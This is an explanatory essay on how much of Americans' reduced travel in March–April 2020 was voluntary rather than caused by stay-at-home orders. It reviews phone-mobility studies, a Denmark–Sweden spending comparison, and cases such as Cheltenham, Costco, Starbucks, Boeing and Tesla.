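While leagues, employers and universities were making their decisions in March 2020, millions of Americans were cutting back on trips on their own. Phone records show that most of them started before any binding order required it. Estimates of voluntary distancing, the share of the fall in trips and contacts that binding orders did not cause, range from about a quarter to about nine-tenths. They vary mainly because researchers measured different kinds of behavior and treated emergency declarations differently.

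### What phones record

Mobility data are anonymized phone-location records, which researchers use to measure trips, visits and time at home. Most come from apps whose users have agreed to share their location. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) reports that SafeGraph, a company that supplied data for many of the American studies, had records from almost 45 million phones, about 10% of the country's devices. SafeGraph treats the place where a phone usually spends the night as the owner's home. It counts a visit when the phone appears at the address of a shop or restaurant, and a business's foot traffic is the number of these visits.

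These records show fairly well how much people moved, but not how safely they behaved. *Association between mobility patterns and COVID-19 transmission in the USA* (Badr, Du and colleagues, 2020), a Johns Hopkins University study, notes that its data cannot separate low-risk trips, such as going alone to a park, from riskier ones, such as going to a grocery store. Phone records also don't show who wore a mask. If a coffee shop is inside a subway station, many of its recorded "visitors" may be passengers walking past. People who share their location are not a random sample of the population, so nobody knows exactly how well they represent it.

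Studies define "staying home" differently. According to *Tracking Public and Private Responses to the COVID-19 Epidemic* (Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), a short walk can count as leaving home in SafeGraph's data. *Observed Mobility Behavior Data Reveal "Social Distancing Inertia"* (Ghader, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) counts anyone who made no trip longer than a mile as having stayed home. Percentages from different studies therefore can't be compared directly.

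Fewer trips generally went with slower spread that spring. Badr and colleagues looked at the 25 counties with the most confirmed cases, leaving out Seattle's because its outbreak began earlier. In 20 of them, the correlation between the number of trips and the growth of cases 11 days later was above 0.7. The link was weaker elsewhere and later on. Jewell, Futoma and colleagues (2021), in *It's complicated*, concluded from a year of county data that mobility was not a reliable leading indicator of infection rates. *Evaluating the effects of population mobility on transmission during the COVID-19 pandemic*, which covers 122 countries, found a close link between mobility and transmission in North America and Western Europe, but no such link in parts of West Africa and Arabia. Phone data are a reasonable but rough stand-in for contact between people in the United States in March and April 2020.

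### When people began to stay home

Cronin and Evans, the Notre Dame economists, used a method from macroeconomics to find the day behavior changed. They took a daily series, such as visits to restaurants, and fitted one curve to the days before a candidate date and another to the days after it. Each curve had its own weekly pattern, since people shop and travel differently on weekends. They repeated this for every date from February 15 to April 15 and picked the date where using two curves instead of one most improved the fit.

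The national series for visits to six kinds of business and for the share of phones that stayed home all day all broke between March 8 and March 14. Visits to entertainment venues and restaurants changed first, and visits to groceries and other essential shops changed last, as one would expect if people gave up the easiest things first. In 45 states, the share of phones at home all day broke between March 10 and March 12. By then few schools had closed, and no state or county had issued a stay-at-home order.

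Other methods give similar results. Residents of all 25 counties in the Johns Hopkins study began to cut their trips between 6 and 29 days before their state's stay-at-home order, according to Medical Xpress' *Individuals physically distanced before state mandates, slowing COVID-19 spread* (2020). This comparison slightly overstates how far ahead of government residents were, because local restrictions came an average of 7.3 days before the state order. But in 23 of the 25 counties, trips had started to fall before the local restrictions too.

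*Asynchrony Between Individual and Government Actions Accounts for Disproportionate Impact of COVID-19* (Abdalla, Abar and colleagues, 2021) covered many more places. It used Google's data on time spent at home in 1,124 counties, all in the 42 states that issued stay-at-home orders, and found that people changed their behavior a median of 12 days before their state's order. In half the counties, the lead was 8 to 17 days. People in the eight states without an order also began spending more time at home.

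The lead was 22 days in South Carolina and 20 in Missouri, but only 5 in California and 4 in Illinois. Ghader and colleagues plotted every state's figures together and found that they rose almost in step, whatever the date of the state's order or the size of its outbreak. This suggests that the longer leads were mostly due to governors issuing orders later, rather than people staying home earlier.

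If cases doubled every three days, 12 days of unchecked growth would multiply them by 16. Unlike one company's early closure, the shift to staying home involved the whole population.

All these figures show when the change began, but most of it came later. Gupta and colleagues cite an analysis by Klein and colleagues, who found that commuting started to drop between March 13 and March 16 and was down by about half in most large metropolitan areas by March 23. Over the same ten days, nearly every state closed its schools, restaurant dining rooms and entertainment venues. The dates show that people did not start staying home because of stay-at-home orders. To measure how much the orders added, researchers had to compare places with different rules.

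### Visits to 2.25 million businesses

Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson, two economists at the University of Chicago, made the best-known comparison of this kind. They tracked weekly customer visits to more than 2.25 million businesses in 110 industries from March 1 to May 16, 2020. Visits fell by about 60% from the start of March to their low point in the week of April 12. Theaters lost almost all their visitors, while shops selling outdoor power equipment gained a few.

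Goolsbee and Syverson measured these changes in log points, where a change in log points is 100 times the change in a number's natural logarithm. For small changes, a log point is almost the same as a percent, but the two diverge as changes get larger. A fall of $x$ log points leaves a fraction $e^{-x/100}$ of the original number. Visits fell by about 90 log points overall, and $e^{-0.9}\approx 0.41$, so roughly 41% of visits remained.

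They began with the method that someone in a hurry might use:

$$\ln(\text{visits}_{iw})=\beta\cdot\text{order}_{cw}+\text{store effect}_i+\varepsilon_{iw}.$$

Here $\text{visits}_{iw}$ is the average number of daily visits to store $i$ in week $w$, and $\text{order}_{cw}$ equals 1 if the store's county was under a stay-at-home order that week and 0 otherwise. The store effect accounts for some stores always being busier than others. The estimate of $\beta$ was −0.714, so visits were 71 log points, or about 51%, lower under an order. On this reading, orders caused most of the collapse in visits.

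This method compares each store's visits in weeks with an order to its visits in weeks without one. Most weeks without an order were in early March, when few people were worried, and the weeks with an order came later, when many more people had died. The method therefore counts the effect of fear as part of the effect of the orders.

Suppose two similar shops stand on opposite sides of a state line, and each has 100 visitors a day in early March. By April, fear has reduced both to 50. One state then issues an order, and the shop there drops to 46. Its visits are down 54% from early March, but comparing it with the shop across the line, which still has 50, shows that the order reduced visits by 8%.

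Goolsbee and Syverson made the second kind of comparison by using commuting zones, which are groups of counties whose residents live and work in the same area. One example is the Quad Cities on the Mississippi River. The Illinois towns of Moline and Rock Island were under a stay-at-home order, while Davenport and Bettendorf, on the Iowa side, never were. The full equation is

$$\ln(\text{visits}_{iw})=\beta\cdot\text{order}_{cw}+\gamma\cdot\text{deaths}_{cw}+\text{store effect}_i+\text{zone-week effect}_{zw}+\varepsilon_{iw},$$

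where $\text{deaths}_{cw}$ is a logarithm-like measure of the county's COVID-19 deaths so far. The zone-week effect absorbs everything that stores in the same commuting zone had in common that week, including the general level of fear. Only differences between neighboring counties remain to estimate $\beta$.

The estimated effect of a county's order shrank as they accounted for more:

| What the estimate accounts for | Effect of a county order, in log points | In percent |
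|---|---|---|
| Each store's usual number of visits | −71.4 | −51% |
| The same, plus any state order | −59.9 | −45% |
| The same, plus deaths in the county | −54.5 | −42% |
| Store, county deaths, and everything shared within a commuting zone that week | −7.6 | −7% |

In their abstract, Goolsbee and Syverson compare a 7-point effect of legal restrictions with a 60-point total fall in visits, which would make the orders' share about 12%. Percentage changes don't add up properly, so the share is better calculated in log points, where it is 7.6 out of 90, or about 8%. Either way, about nine-tenths of the fall would have happened without the stay-at-home orders.

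The result was similar at both kinds of border. The estimate was 6.8 log points in zones next to a place that never had an order, and 8.0 in the other zones, where neighboring counties or states issued orders at different times.

### Signs that fear kept people away

Even within a commuting zone, visits fell more in counties with more deaths, as we would expect if people stayed away because they were afraid of infection. Goolsbee and Syverson calculate that this relationship, taken at face value, would account for a fall of around 30% over the whole period, half of the total decline. This extrapolates a long way from small local differences, but it suggests that local deaths mattered much more than local orders.

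People also avoided crowded stores. Goolsbee and Syverson ranked the businesses in each industry and state by how busy they had been in January. At the low point in April, visits were down by more than 70% at the busiest fifth and about 45% at the quietest fifth. The pattern wasn't seasonal, because it didn't appear in the same months of 2019. The shift away from busy stores was larger in places with more deaths. Orders also kept customers away from the largest stores, so fear doesn't explain all of the difference, but no order required people to choose a quiet grocery over a busy one.

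Some states and counties had ended their orders by mid-May. Visits had fallen by about 8% when the orders began and rose by about 5% when they ended, and the difference in size was not statistically significant. If the orders had been keeping many willing customers at home, visits should have risen much more. The data cover only a few weeks after the earliest repeals, though, and Gupta and colleagues warned that pent-up demand for social contact could make lifting restrictions affect behavior differently from imposing them.

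### What a border comparison cannot detect

Comparing neighbors measures only the effects of what differed between them. On March 16 the White House asked people on both sides of every state line to avoid unnecessary contact, and both sides had seen the basketball season stop five days earlier. The zone-week effect absorbs whatever those events did to foot traffic. It also absorbs much of the effect of closing schools and restaurants, because neighboring states often closed them at about the same time. The 7% is therefore the effect of a stay-at-home order in a place where most of the other restrictions already applied.

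An order may also change behavior across the border. Davenport residents could read about the order in Rock Island, and some may have decided to stay home too. A retail chain might close its stores in both towns. Either response would make the two towns look more alike, so comparing them would understate the order's effect. Goolsbee and Syverson worried about the opposite error, that people under an order might drive across the border for a haircut, which would make the effect look larger. They checked whether customers were traveling farther and found no sign of it. They have no comparable test for fear or caution spreading across a border.

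The comparison also cannot show what would have happened if no government had issued orders. Orders probably prevented some infections, so outbreaks would have grown larger without them. Frightened people might then have stayed home even more, but only after more people near them had fallen ill or died.

Visits also shifted between businesses in ways that the total doesn't show. According to Goolsbee and Syverson, orders restricting restaurants and bars cut visits to them by almost 30% and raised visits to grocers and other food shops by 27%. Orders closing "non-essential" businesses also greatly reduced visits to them, while visits to "essential" ones rose by roughly as much. These shifts nearly cancel out in total visits but not in infections, since an hour in a crowded bar spreads more infection than a trip to buy food. The small overall effect on visits is therefore weak evidence that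 orders had a small effect on infections, and Goolsbee and Syverson cite several studies that found stay-at-home orders slowed the spread.

### Fewer visits, or a whole day at home

Cronin and Evans used phone data from the same company but estimated separate effects for emergency declarations, stay-at-home orders, school closures, and bans on restaurant dining, entertainment, and gatherings of more than 50. They followed every county from mid-February until 30 days after its emergency declaration, and allowed for the time since the county's first case and first death.

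By their estimate, private choices account for between 74% and 83% of the decline in visits to restaurants, hotels, entertainment venues, non-essential shops and offices, which is broadly in line with the border comparison. Restrictions account for just under half of the decline in visits to essential shops and nearly three-quarters of the increase in the share of phones that stayed home all day.

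Restrictions can account for such different shares because the measures depend on different decisions. Someone who goes out once a day instead of four times has cut their trips by 75% but still doesn't count as home all day. To count, they have to give up the last trip too, and for many people that trip was to a school. Students, parents and school staff carry a large share of phones and could hardly stay home all day while schools were open. School closures alone explain 27% of the increase in phones at home all day, more than any other single policy.

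The figure for essential shops is odd, because every order allowed people to buy food and medicine. Cronin and Evans think that orders also worked as warnings, and that people who heard the governor had closed the state concluded that the virus was dangerous and went to the supermarket less often. If so, part of the effect they attribute to restrictions was a voluntary reaction to news of them.

Cronin and Evans's "private" share includes decisions that organizations made for individuals. Foot traffic falls when customers stay away, but also when a business closes. Macy's and Nordstrom closed all their American department stores on March 17 without a national order. The trend in office visits broke on March 13 or 14 in most states, and Cronin and Evans think employers' decisions about remote work probably drove that change. A Microsoft engineer who worked from home on the company's recommendation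 was distancing voluntarily only in the sense that no government had required it.

The estimates also depend on which other variables the model includes. The average American's county recorded its first death within about three days of its stay-at-home order, so the effects of the two are difficult to separate. A study that ignores the deaths will make the orders look more powerful. When Cronin and Evans left first cases and deaths out of the calculation, the estimated effects of the orders rose by 60% on average.

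Several other studies found that orders mattered more. Cronin and Evans cite work by Abouk and Heydari and by Dave and colleagues, who found that stay-at-home orders raised distancing by roughly 40% within two to three weeks. Because few people normally stay home all day, a large percentage increase can be a small change in the share who do. In percentage points, the estimates Cronin and Evans quote from two studies are between 1.5 and 4. Ghader and colleagues found a slightly larger change, with the share of people staying home on average 4.3 points higher in the week after an order than in the week before. That comparison doesn't account for anything else that happened in those two weeks. Nationally, the share rose from 20% to 35% in about two weeks of March, then stayed there for the three weeks to April 10 while cases kept rising.

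Goolsbee and Syverson summarize two more studies that suggest orders mattered. One group attributed 60% of the fall in employment to state distancing policies, but could not rule out that employment had begun to fall before the policies took effect. Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber found that lockdowns greatly reduced household spending, but they relied on survey respondents to say whether they were under lockdown, and frightened people may be more likely to say they were.

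Two later studies of phone data found that both causes mattered. Pan, Darzi and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying human mobility behaviour changes during the COVID-19 outbreak*, followed 100 million devices from February to May and found that government orders and the severity of the local outbreak each contributed significantly to distancing. Besley and Dray (2022), in *Pandemic responsiveness*, found that people reacted to local outbreaks even in places without restrictions on movement, and more strongly in places with them. Orders therefore seem to have made people more responsive to bad news, which is a reason not to treat the two causes as competing explanations.

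### Does an emergency declaration count?

Gupta and colleagues found little evidence that stay-at-home orders induced distancing, but large effects from emergency declarations, which restricted almost nobody. This seems at first to conflict with the other findings. They counted the days since each state's declaration and compared the state with others on the same date. After twenty days, a declaration had increased the time people spent at home by 22% and reduced an index of how many other phones each phone encountered by 45%. School closures and announcements of a state's first case also reduced some kinds of movement, but these results varied more between measures.

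They then used the estimates to work out what would have happened without the declarations. Average time at home rose from 9.1 hours a day in early March to 13.9 hours in the second week of April. Without the declarations, they calculate, it would have reached only 11.3 hours. The part that would have happened anyway is therefore

$$\frac{11.3-9.1}{13.9-9.1}\approx 45\%,$$

and they attribute the remaining 55% to the declarations.

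Cronin and Evans also found that declarations accounted for 7% to 28% of the change, depending on the measure. They counted that share as private because a declaration obliges nobody to do anything. Counting it as public would have lowered their private share for restaurants, hotels and the rest by 7 to 28 points, in the worst case from 74% to 46%. Some of the disagreement between the studies is therefore only about whether to classify declarations as public or private.

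Whether the response to an emergency declaration counts as private depends on the question. Declarations didn't require anyone to stay home, so people who stayed home because of one were distancing voluntarily. Brookings' *Mandated and voluntary social distancing during the COVID-19 epidemic* (2020), a summary of later work by three of the same researchers, treats declarations as information, in the same group as announcements of the first local cases and deaths. But if the question is whether people would have protected themselves had the government said nothing, the response can't count as private, because a governor who declares an emergency tells people something they may not have believed before.

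The 55% estimate seems too high. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the effect they attribute to a declaration may reflect the policies that soon followed it. Stay-at-home orders came about 16 days after the declaration on average, and schools and restaurants had usually closed before that. A change measured 20 days after a declaration therefore includes much of the effect of binding orders.

The other reason is that behavior changed in 45 states within three days of one another. Washington declared its emergency on February 29 and West Virginia on March 16, so if residents had been waiting for their own governor, the changes should have been spread over about two weeks. Ghader and colleagues suggest that people were reacting to the growing number of cases nationally or to the national declaration of March 13, but by Cronin and Evans's dates most states had already changed by then. The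 news that reached everyone at once, including the first days of the stock market's wild swings, the word "pandemic" and the suspension of the NBA season, fits the pattern better. State declarations may well have deepened a change already under way.

### Denmark and Sweden

Denmark and Sweden offer a cleaner contrast than two American counties because their national governments made different choices. Denmark relied on laws and executive orders, while Sweden relied mostly on guidelines and recommendations, according to *Social Distancing Policies in the Coronavirus Battle*. Both countries had been similarly exposed to the virus when Denmark shut down.

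Andersen, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Pandemic, Shutdown and Consumer Spending*, compared spending by customers of a large bank that operates in both Denmark and Sweden. Spending fell by around 25% in Sweden and by about 4 percentage points more in Denmark. If Danes would otherwise have behaved like Swedes, Denmark's shutdown caused 4 of the 29 points, or about 14%, and the rest of the fall would have happened without it. This is close to the American border result, although it comes from bank records instead of phone data and from a different kind of society.

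As with American shops, the total hides a difference in who stayed home. University of Copenhagen's *In Scandinavia, corona restrictions only led to minor drop in consumer spending* explains that the Danish rules reduced spending by young people, especially in restaurants and bars. The researchers think this probably curbed the spread of the virus, so older Danes did not have to isolate as much as older Swedes. Under voluntary distancing, the people in most danger had the strongest reason to stay home. The Danish rules shifted some of the burden of staying home to people who were in less danger but could infect others.

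Sweden had noticeably higher rates of death and hospitalization than Denmark between March and October 2020. *Social Distancing Policies in the Coronavirus Battle* cautions that it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the choice between laws and recommendations. Andersson, in *Voluntary or mandatory restrictions?*, compared European countries over 2020 and found more voluntary distancing where infection rates were high, and that each additional restriction reduced deaths only slightly. But governments often add restrictions when they expect the epidemic to worsen, which can make the restrictions look less useful than they are. The bank data measure spending, so they can't show how the policies affected deaths.

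### Who could afford to stay home

Voluntary distancing was easier for some people than for others. Gupta and colleagues found that between March 1 and March 31, time at home rose more in counties with higher household incomes. Once they adjusted for income and other characteristics, it also rose more in counties with more poverty and more uninsured people. Large cities distanced more than rural areas, where a larger share of work may have been impossible to stop. Counties that had voted more heavily Republican in 2016 distanced less.

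Besley and Dray, who had records from about 20 million smartphones, also found that high-income and more educated counties responded more to local outbreaks. The type of work people do there is probably a large part of the reason. *Characterizing collective physical distancing in the U.S. during the first nine months* used data from more than 5.5 million devices and found that commuting fell further in areas where more people had jobs they could do remotely.

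Poorer and less educated places were not much slower to change their behavior. Abdalla and colleagues estimated that the county with the largest share of adults without a high school diploma did so about one day later than the county with the smallest share. The difference was about half a day between the counties with the largest and smallest shares of racial and ethnic minorities. Together, all the social and economic characteristics they examined explained only about 12% of the variation in timing that remained after accounting for differences between states. A one-day delay matters a little when cases double every three days. Abdalla and colleagues suggest that the delay may partly explain the heavier toll of the disease in these communities, but it seems too short to explain much of it.

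A bigger difference was how much people could cut their travel once they had started. Ghader and colleagues found that work trips fell by about 50% nationally. They describe the leveling-off in late March as "inertia", a reluctance to give up habits, but acknowledge that many of the remaining trips may have been essential. For a cashier or a warehouse worker, staying home could mean losing pay, and stay-at-home orders that exempted essential work did not change that. Phone records don't show whether these workers had any choice about going out.

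County averages also hide differences between residents. A wealthy county contains cleaners and delivery drivers as well as lawyers, and its average can show a steep drop in travel while some residents travel as much as before. Badr and colleagues note that their data contain no social or demographic information and may not represent older people, the chronically ill or low-income groups well. The studies therefore provide much better evidence that Americans as a whole acted before their governments than of which Americans did so.

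## Organizations that kept operating

People mostly remember the organizations that stopped early in March 2020, but counting only those would make private organizations look more cautious than they were. Many others carried on until a new rule, a death or public pressure changed their plans. The owner of the Washington Wizards and the organizer of South by Southwest had also meant to carry on. Some organizations had the government's approval, while others kept going after officials had advised or even ordered them to stop.

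### The Cheltenham Festival

The Jockey Club, which runs several of Britain's leading racecourses, held its four-day Cheltenham Festival of horse racing in the west of England from March 10 to 13. The festival drew 251,684 people, according to Racing365's *Cheltenham officials reflect as Festival draws to a close* (2020), only 5.6% fewer than the previous year's record crowd.

*SAGE 12 minutes* (2020) records that on March 3 SAGE, the scientific group that advises British ministers in emergencies, saw "currently no evidence that cancelling large events would be effective" and was concerned that people might gather elsewhere instead. On March 9 the culture secretary, Oliver Dowden, told the BBC that there was no reason to cancel events or stay away from them, The42 (2020) reported. On the third day of the festival the prime minister, Boris Johnson, repeated that there was little medical reason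 for a ban, according to Racing Post's *PM gives thumbs-up to sporting events but coronavirus bans remain a possibility*.

Cancelling would therefore have meant acting against official advice, as the GSMA did in Barcelona. But the ministers sounded surer than their advisers. A lack of evidence that cancelling would help is not evidence that crowds are safe, and at the same meeting SAGE asked its members to record how confident they were in the evidence for each measure.

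Dowden later explained that the danger in a large crowd comes from the people immediately around you, so the risk is about the same as in a pub or a restaurant (SBC News, *Government and racing face criticism for Cheltenham 2020 go-ahead*, 2020). That may be roughly right for one person on one afternoon, but it leaves out where the people came from and where they went next. Andrew Preston, a microbiologist at the University of Bath, pointed out that the festival gathered people from all over the United Kingdom and Ireland, mixed them and sent them home. Many racegoers also faced the risk of the pub in addition to that of the grandstand because, according to local councillor John Payne, they stayed in the area and went into town in the evenings, unlike a rugby crowd.

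The Irish Times' *Cheltenham cited Boris Johnson's Twickenham trip as a reason* quotes both men and describes a letter the racecourse sent to the borough council just before the festival. The racecourse gave government guidance as its main reason for going ahead. It noted that Johnson had attended an international rugby match the previous Saturday, and quoted Scotland's chief medical officer, who thought open-air gatherings had very little effect on the spread of the virus. It also said the festival was worth £100 million or more to the local economy. On site, the organizers added hundreds of hand sanitizer dispensers and extra wash basins.

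Nick Rust, who then led the British Horseracing Authority, the sport's regulator, said much the same in April. SBC News quotes him as saying that there had been "massive calls" for racing to follow the government's advice and carry on, and that racing's own medical officers had agreed. Racing365's *Horseracing officials feared missed Covid-19 update ahead of Cheltenham Festival* (2020) describes emails that fit this account. The authority was waiting for instructions, and before the festival it wrote to the government to check that it was on the list for calls and briefings.

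Cheltenham's organizers had other information. By March 12 Britain had confirmed 596 cases, and the government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, said that as many as 10,000 people might be infected. Racing Post reported the same day that French tracks had already raced without crowds, Irish tracks would do so from Friday, and three American tracks were following. Cheltenham could have held the races without spectators, though it would have lost the money they spent.

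Bettors expected the Jockey Club's next big event, the Grand National, to be cancelled before the government changed its advice. On March 12, three weeks before the race, odds on the betting exchange Betfair implied about a 28% chance that it would go ahead, after scaling the odds for and against to add up to 100%. Only about £40,000 had been traded, so this estimate is rough. Four days later, the government advised against social contact and said that emergency services would stop supporting mass gatherings. The Jockey Club's *2020 Randox Health Grand National Festival cancelled due to Coronavirus* (2020) cites both changes as the reason for cancelling the race that day. The Jockey Club cancelled within hours of the guidance changing, which suggests that it had let the government make both this decision and the earlier one to keep operating.

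The harm the festival did is hard to measure. Edge Health, a company that analyzes data for Britain's health service, linked it to 37 additional deaths by comparing nearby hospitals with similar ones elsewhere, according to Medical Xpress' *Liverpool-Atletico match linked to '41 additional' virus deaths* (2020). The same method gave 41 deaths for a soccer match in Liverpool on March 11, which about 3,000 visiting supporters attended from Madrid, then a much worse-affected city. The American arena studies could compare dozens of games, but this estimate rests on one festival, so anything else that set Gloucestershire apart that month would affect it too. Critics also noted that Gloucestershire's hospitals had recorded 125 deaths by late April, against 67 in Swindon and 45 in Bath, but raw counts don't account for how many people each hospital serves. Preston thought that without community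 testing nobody would ever know the festival's effect. The festival very probably spread the virus, and 37 deaths is a plausible guess at the local toll. That figure doesn't cover infections that racegoers took home to Ireland or the north of England.

Mass gatherings also had an indirect effect. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that they reinforced the message that close contact was acceptable, as Nation.Cymru's *Government 'chaos' and failure to tackle Covid cost 23,000 lives, inquiry finds* (2025) reports. Cheltenham's letter shows that the racecourse was reassured by the prime minister's attendance at a rugby match, and its own crowd of a quarter of a million could then reassure others in the same way.

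### Costco, Starbucks and Boeing

King County, which includes Seattle, recommended remote work on March 4, but Costco, a warehouse retailer based there, kept telling its office staff to come in. According to BuzzFeed News, its chief executive, Craig Jelinek, reasoned that if store employees had to work in person, office staff should too. Rantz (2020), a Seattle radio host, reported that the company had ruled out telecommuting at its head office over "equity and fairness."

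On Saturday, March 14, a 59-year-old agent in Costco's travel department took an extra shift to help customers cancel cruises. Colleagues later told BuzzFeed News that she was coughing so hard it shook her whole body. She died of COVID-19 that Sunday or Monday; reports disagree on the day. After her death, Costco did not immediately send everyone home. BuzzFeed News' *Costco Made Corporate Staff Come To The Office* described employees' anger that the campus was still open. Fry writes that Costco dropped the requirement to work at the office after the death and several more positive tests.

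Bringing staff into an office does not help cashiers, and it adds contacts among the office staff, some of whom go on to infect others. Costco could have closed its office and still paid its store workers more or protected them better. Its argument deserves some sympathy, though, since Amazon's remote-work policy had left out warehouse workers and drivers.

Starbucks had more warning than almost any other American retailer because it had closed 80% of its Chinese stores during the outbreak there. When an employee at a downtown Seattle store fell ill on March 6, the company cleaned the store and reopened it a few days later. On March 15 it switched to takeaway orders only, though customers could still order at the register. On March 20 it closed most of its cafes in the United States and Canada for two weeks, with exceptions in and around hospitals, but kept drive-throughs and deliveries going,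 according to The Washington Times (2020).

By then 37,400 baristas and customers had signed a petition to close the stores. Aniya Johnson, an employee in Philadelphia who had started it on a whim, told Fry that coffee was "not an essential service". "Lattes aren't 'essential'," the Starbucks executive Rossann Williams wrote to staff, but added that governments were asking food outlets to stay open for pickup and delivery where possible. Vice (2020) noted that the stay-at-home orders issued by then did make that request.

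The petition may have hastened a decision that was coming anyway, but its timing is not evidence of anything more. Starbucks told Fry that it had drawn on its experience in China and on concern for employees and communities. Luna reported in a restaurant trade publication that Williams's letter also cited very busy cafes and the company's need to do more to slow the spread. States were also banning restaurant dining that week.

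Boeing kept operating the longest of the three. It had about 70,000 employees around Seattle, more than 35,000 of them at its factory in Everett, and its status as an essential business allowed it to continue building airplanes. In the third week of March, it had 18 confirmed cases in the region and about 1,000 more employees in quarantine, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Boeing to suspend production in Puget Sound area amid coronavirus outbreak*.

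Workers at Boeing's Everett plant complained that hand sanitizer had run out and that they could not stay six feet apart. In the Everett Herald's *Boeing plants here to close; infected Everett worker dies*, one employee describes a protest that broke out after a colleague tested positive and the company would not let coworkers quarantine. According to the employee, most of the area stopped work, crane crews blew their horns, and mechanics ran their rivet guns to make noise until security guards broke up the protest. Boeing responded to such complaints by saying it was following health authorities' guidance and cleaning to "an enhanced standard."

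On Sunday, March 22, an inspector from the Everett factory died. The next morning Boeing announced that it would suspend production in the region for 14 days, starting March 25. Boeing (2020) attributed the suspension to Washington's state of emergency and the company's continuing assessment of the virus's spread. It did not mention the death, which PBS reported the company was still trying to confirm. Employees who could not work from home would get ten working days of paid leave, double the usual policy.

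The death is the most likely trigger, but Boeing also had less to lose by then. It had largely stopped making the 737 Max in January because regulators had grounded the plane, and Clough and Johnsson (2020) reported that the new suspension left it with one fully working jetliner factory, in South Carolina. Kevin Michaels, an aerospace consultant, told the Everett Herald that demand for large jets had collapsed and that a shutdown would strengthen Boeing's case for government aid. Boeing kept the South Carolina factory running and closed only where its workers were sick and angry, whereas Microsoft had applied King County's advice to its offices in California.

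Boeing announced that it would suspend production on the same day as Washington's stay-at-home order. MyNorthwest's *Boeing to suspend production operations in response to coronavirus* (2020) reported that pressure for such an order was building at the time. Boeing counts as an early mover by the loosest standard, acting before a binding order, but mainly because that standard is so loose. The pause lasted nearly four weeks, until Boeing began a phased restart in the week after April 16 (Boeing, 2020).

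### Cruise lines, Tesla and the meatpackers

Cruise lines also only narrowly count as early movers, because they acted a day or two before the US government ordered them to stop and four or five days after it advised Americans against cruises. They had known since February how widely the virus could spread on a ship. More than 700 of the roughly 3,700 people aboard the Diamond Princess, which Japan quarantined off Yokohama, caught it. The lines added health screening and kept sailing. On March 8 the State Department advised Americans, especially those with health problems, not to travel on cruise ships. Princess Cruises, which had two of the worst outbreaks on its ships, stopped on March 12, and the industry's trade association announced a 30-day suspension from American ports on March 13. The CDC prohibited cruises the next day.

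Tesla is the only company here that kept operating despite a binding order. Its car factory in Fremont, California, employed about 10,000 people and stayed open after Alameda County issued a stay-at-home order on March 16. The county sheriff's office said publicly on March 17 that Tesla was not an essential business, while the company pointed to conflicting guidance from different levels of government. On March 19 Tesla agreed to stop production at the end of March 23, so it made cars for about a week under an order that the county interpreted as forbidding it. In May, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, restarted production before the county had agreed. The county negotiated a safety plan with the company and did not close the plant.

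Meatpacking plants had the strongest claim to be essential and some of the worst conditions, with workers standing shoulder to shoulder along fast production lines in cold rooms. Smithfield Foods closed its pork plant in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, indefinitely on April 12, after more than 200 employees tested positive and the governor and the mayor asked for a two-week shutdown. Smithfield's chief executive warned that such closures were pushing the country "perilously close to the edge" in its meat supply. By April 27 the CDC had counted 4,913 infected workers and 20 deaths at 115 meat and poultry plants in 19 states. The next day President Trump signed an executive order pressing meat companies to keep their plants open.

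### What stopping would have cost, and who was at risk

Building aircraft, butchering hogs and serving cruise passengers can't be done from home, so for most of these companies stopping the activity meant stopping the income. Even a partial stop was expensive. Starbucks's comparable sales were down by as much as 70% in the last week of March, according to Fortune (2020). Costco's head office is the exception. Much of its work could have moved online and its stores were overrun with customers, so money explains little of its decision to stay open. An idea about fairness seems to explain much of it.

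The danger also fell mostly on people who had no part in the decision to keep operating, including mechanics, baristas, ships' crews, and Cheltenham residents who had never bought a ticket. Boeing's mechanics and Starbucks's baristas could push back because their employers needed them, as the NBA needed its players, and all three groups spoke up before the activity stopped. Residents near the Cheltenham racecourse could do little except write to the council.

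Most of the organizations said in their defense that they had followed the rules. This is a fairly good defense for Cheltenham, since the government had been specific and a racecourse has no epidemiologists to challenge SAGE. It is weaker for Boeing, because an exemption from closing meant that officials thought the work worth continuing, not that they had checked the spacing on the factory floor.

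Supplying essential goods was a good reason to keep selling meat and groceries, but companies used it far more broadly. Ikea, Nordstrom and Gap had closed their stores by about March 20. BuzzFeed News found that the retailers still open the following week had mostly decided for themselves that they were essential. They included GameStop, which sells video games, and the craft chains Michaels and Jo-Ann.

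## What the early movers had in common, and the limits of private caution

Most of the organizations that acted before a binding order in March 2020 did so after a health authority had advised caution. The exhibitors that left Mobile World Congress are the clearest exception. The table also includes organizations that kept operating, because a trait both groups shared can't explain why one group stopped.

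| Case | Ahead of what? | Trigger | Cost of stopping | People at risk | Who could decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile World Congress | Acted against Spanish and Catalan advice | Withdrawals by LG, Ericsson and then many others | Low for large exhibitors, high for the GSMA | Exhibitors' staff, visitors, Barcelona residents | Each exhibitor, then the GSMA's board |
| South by Southwest | Nothing; the city cancelled it | City order | Possibly ruinous | Festivalgoers, Austin residents | Organizer or city |
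| NBA | Orders in most cities, but not advice against crowds | A player's positive test | High | Players, staff, fans | Commissioner |
| Premier League | Orders and public advice | Infections at two clubs | High | Players, staff, fans | Football authorities |
| Microsoft and Amazon offices | Orders, but a few hours behind county advice | County advice, infected workers | Low | Office staff and their contacts | Executives |
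| Early universities | Orders; went further than local advice | Nearby cases, spring recess, other universities | Moderate | Students, staff, families | University leaders |
| Individuals | Orders, and often the national advice of March 16 | National news, local cases and deaths | Low for office workers, high for many others | Themselves, their households, strangers | Each person |
| Cruise lines | Orders, by a day or two, but not advice | Outbreaks on ships | High | Passengers, crews | Each company |
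| Boeing's Seattle-area plants | Announced on the day of the state's order | Probably an employee's death | High, but falling | Factory workers and their households | Company |
| Costco's head office | At least 11 days behind county advice | An employee's death | Low | Office staff and their contacts | Chief executive |
| Cheltenham Festival | Nothing; continued in line with advice | None; it ran to the end | High | Racegoers, local residents | Jockey Club |
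| Tesla's Fremont plant | About a week behind a binding order | County pressure | High | Factory workers and their households | Company, then county |

### Testing the explanations

A dozen well-known cases can't settle why some organizations acted early, and people remember some of them only because they turned out well or badly. Universities are the only group for which researchers compared hundreds of similar institutions. A single case can still count against an explanation if the organization had the supposed cause of early action but carried on as usual.

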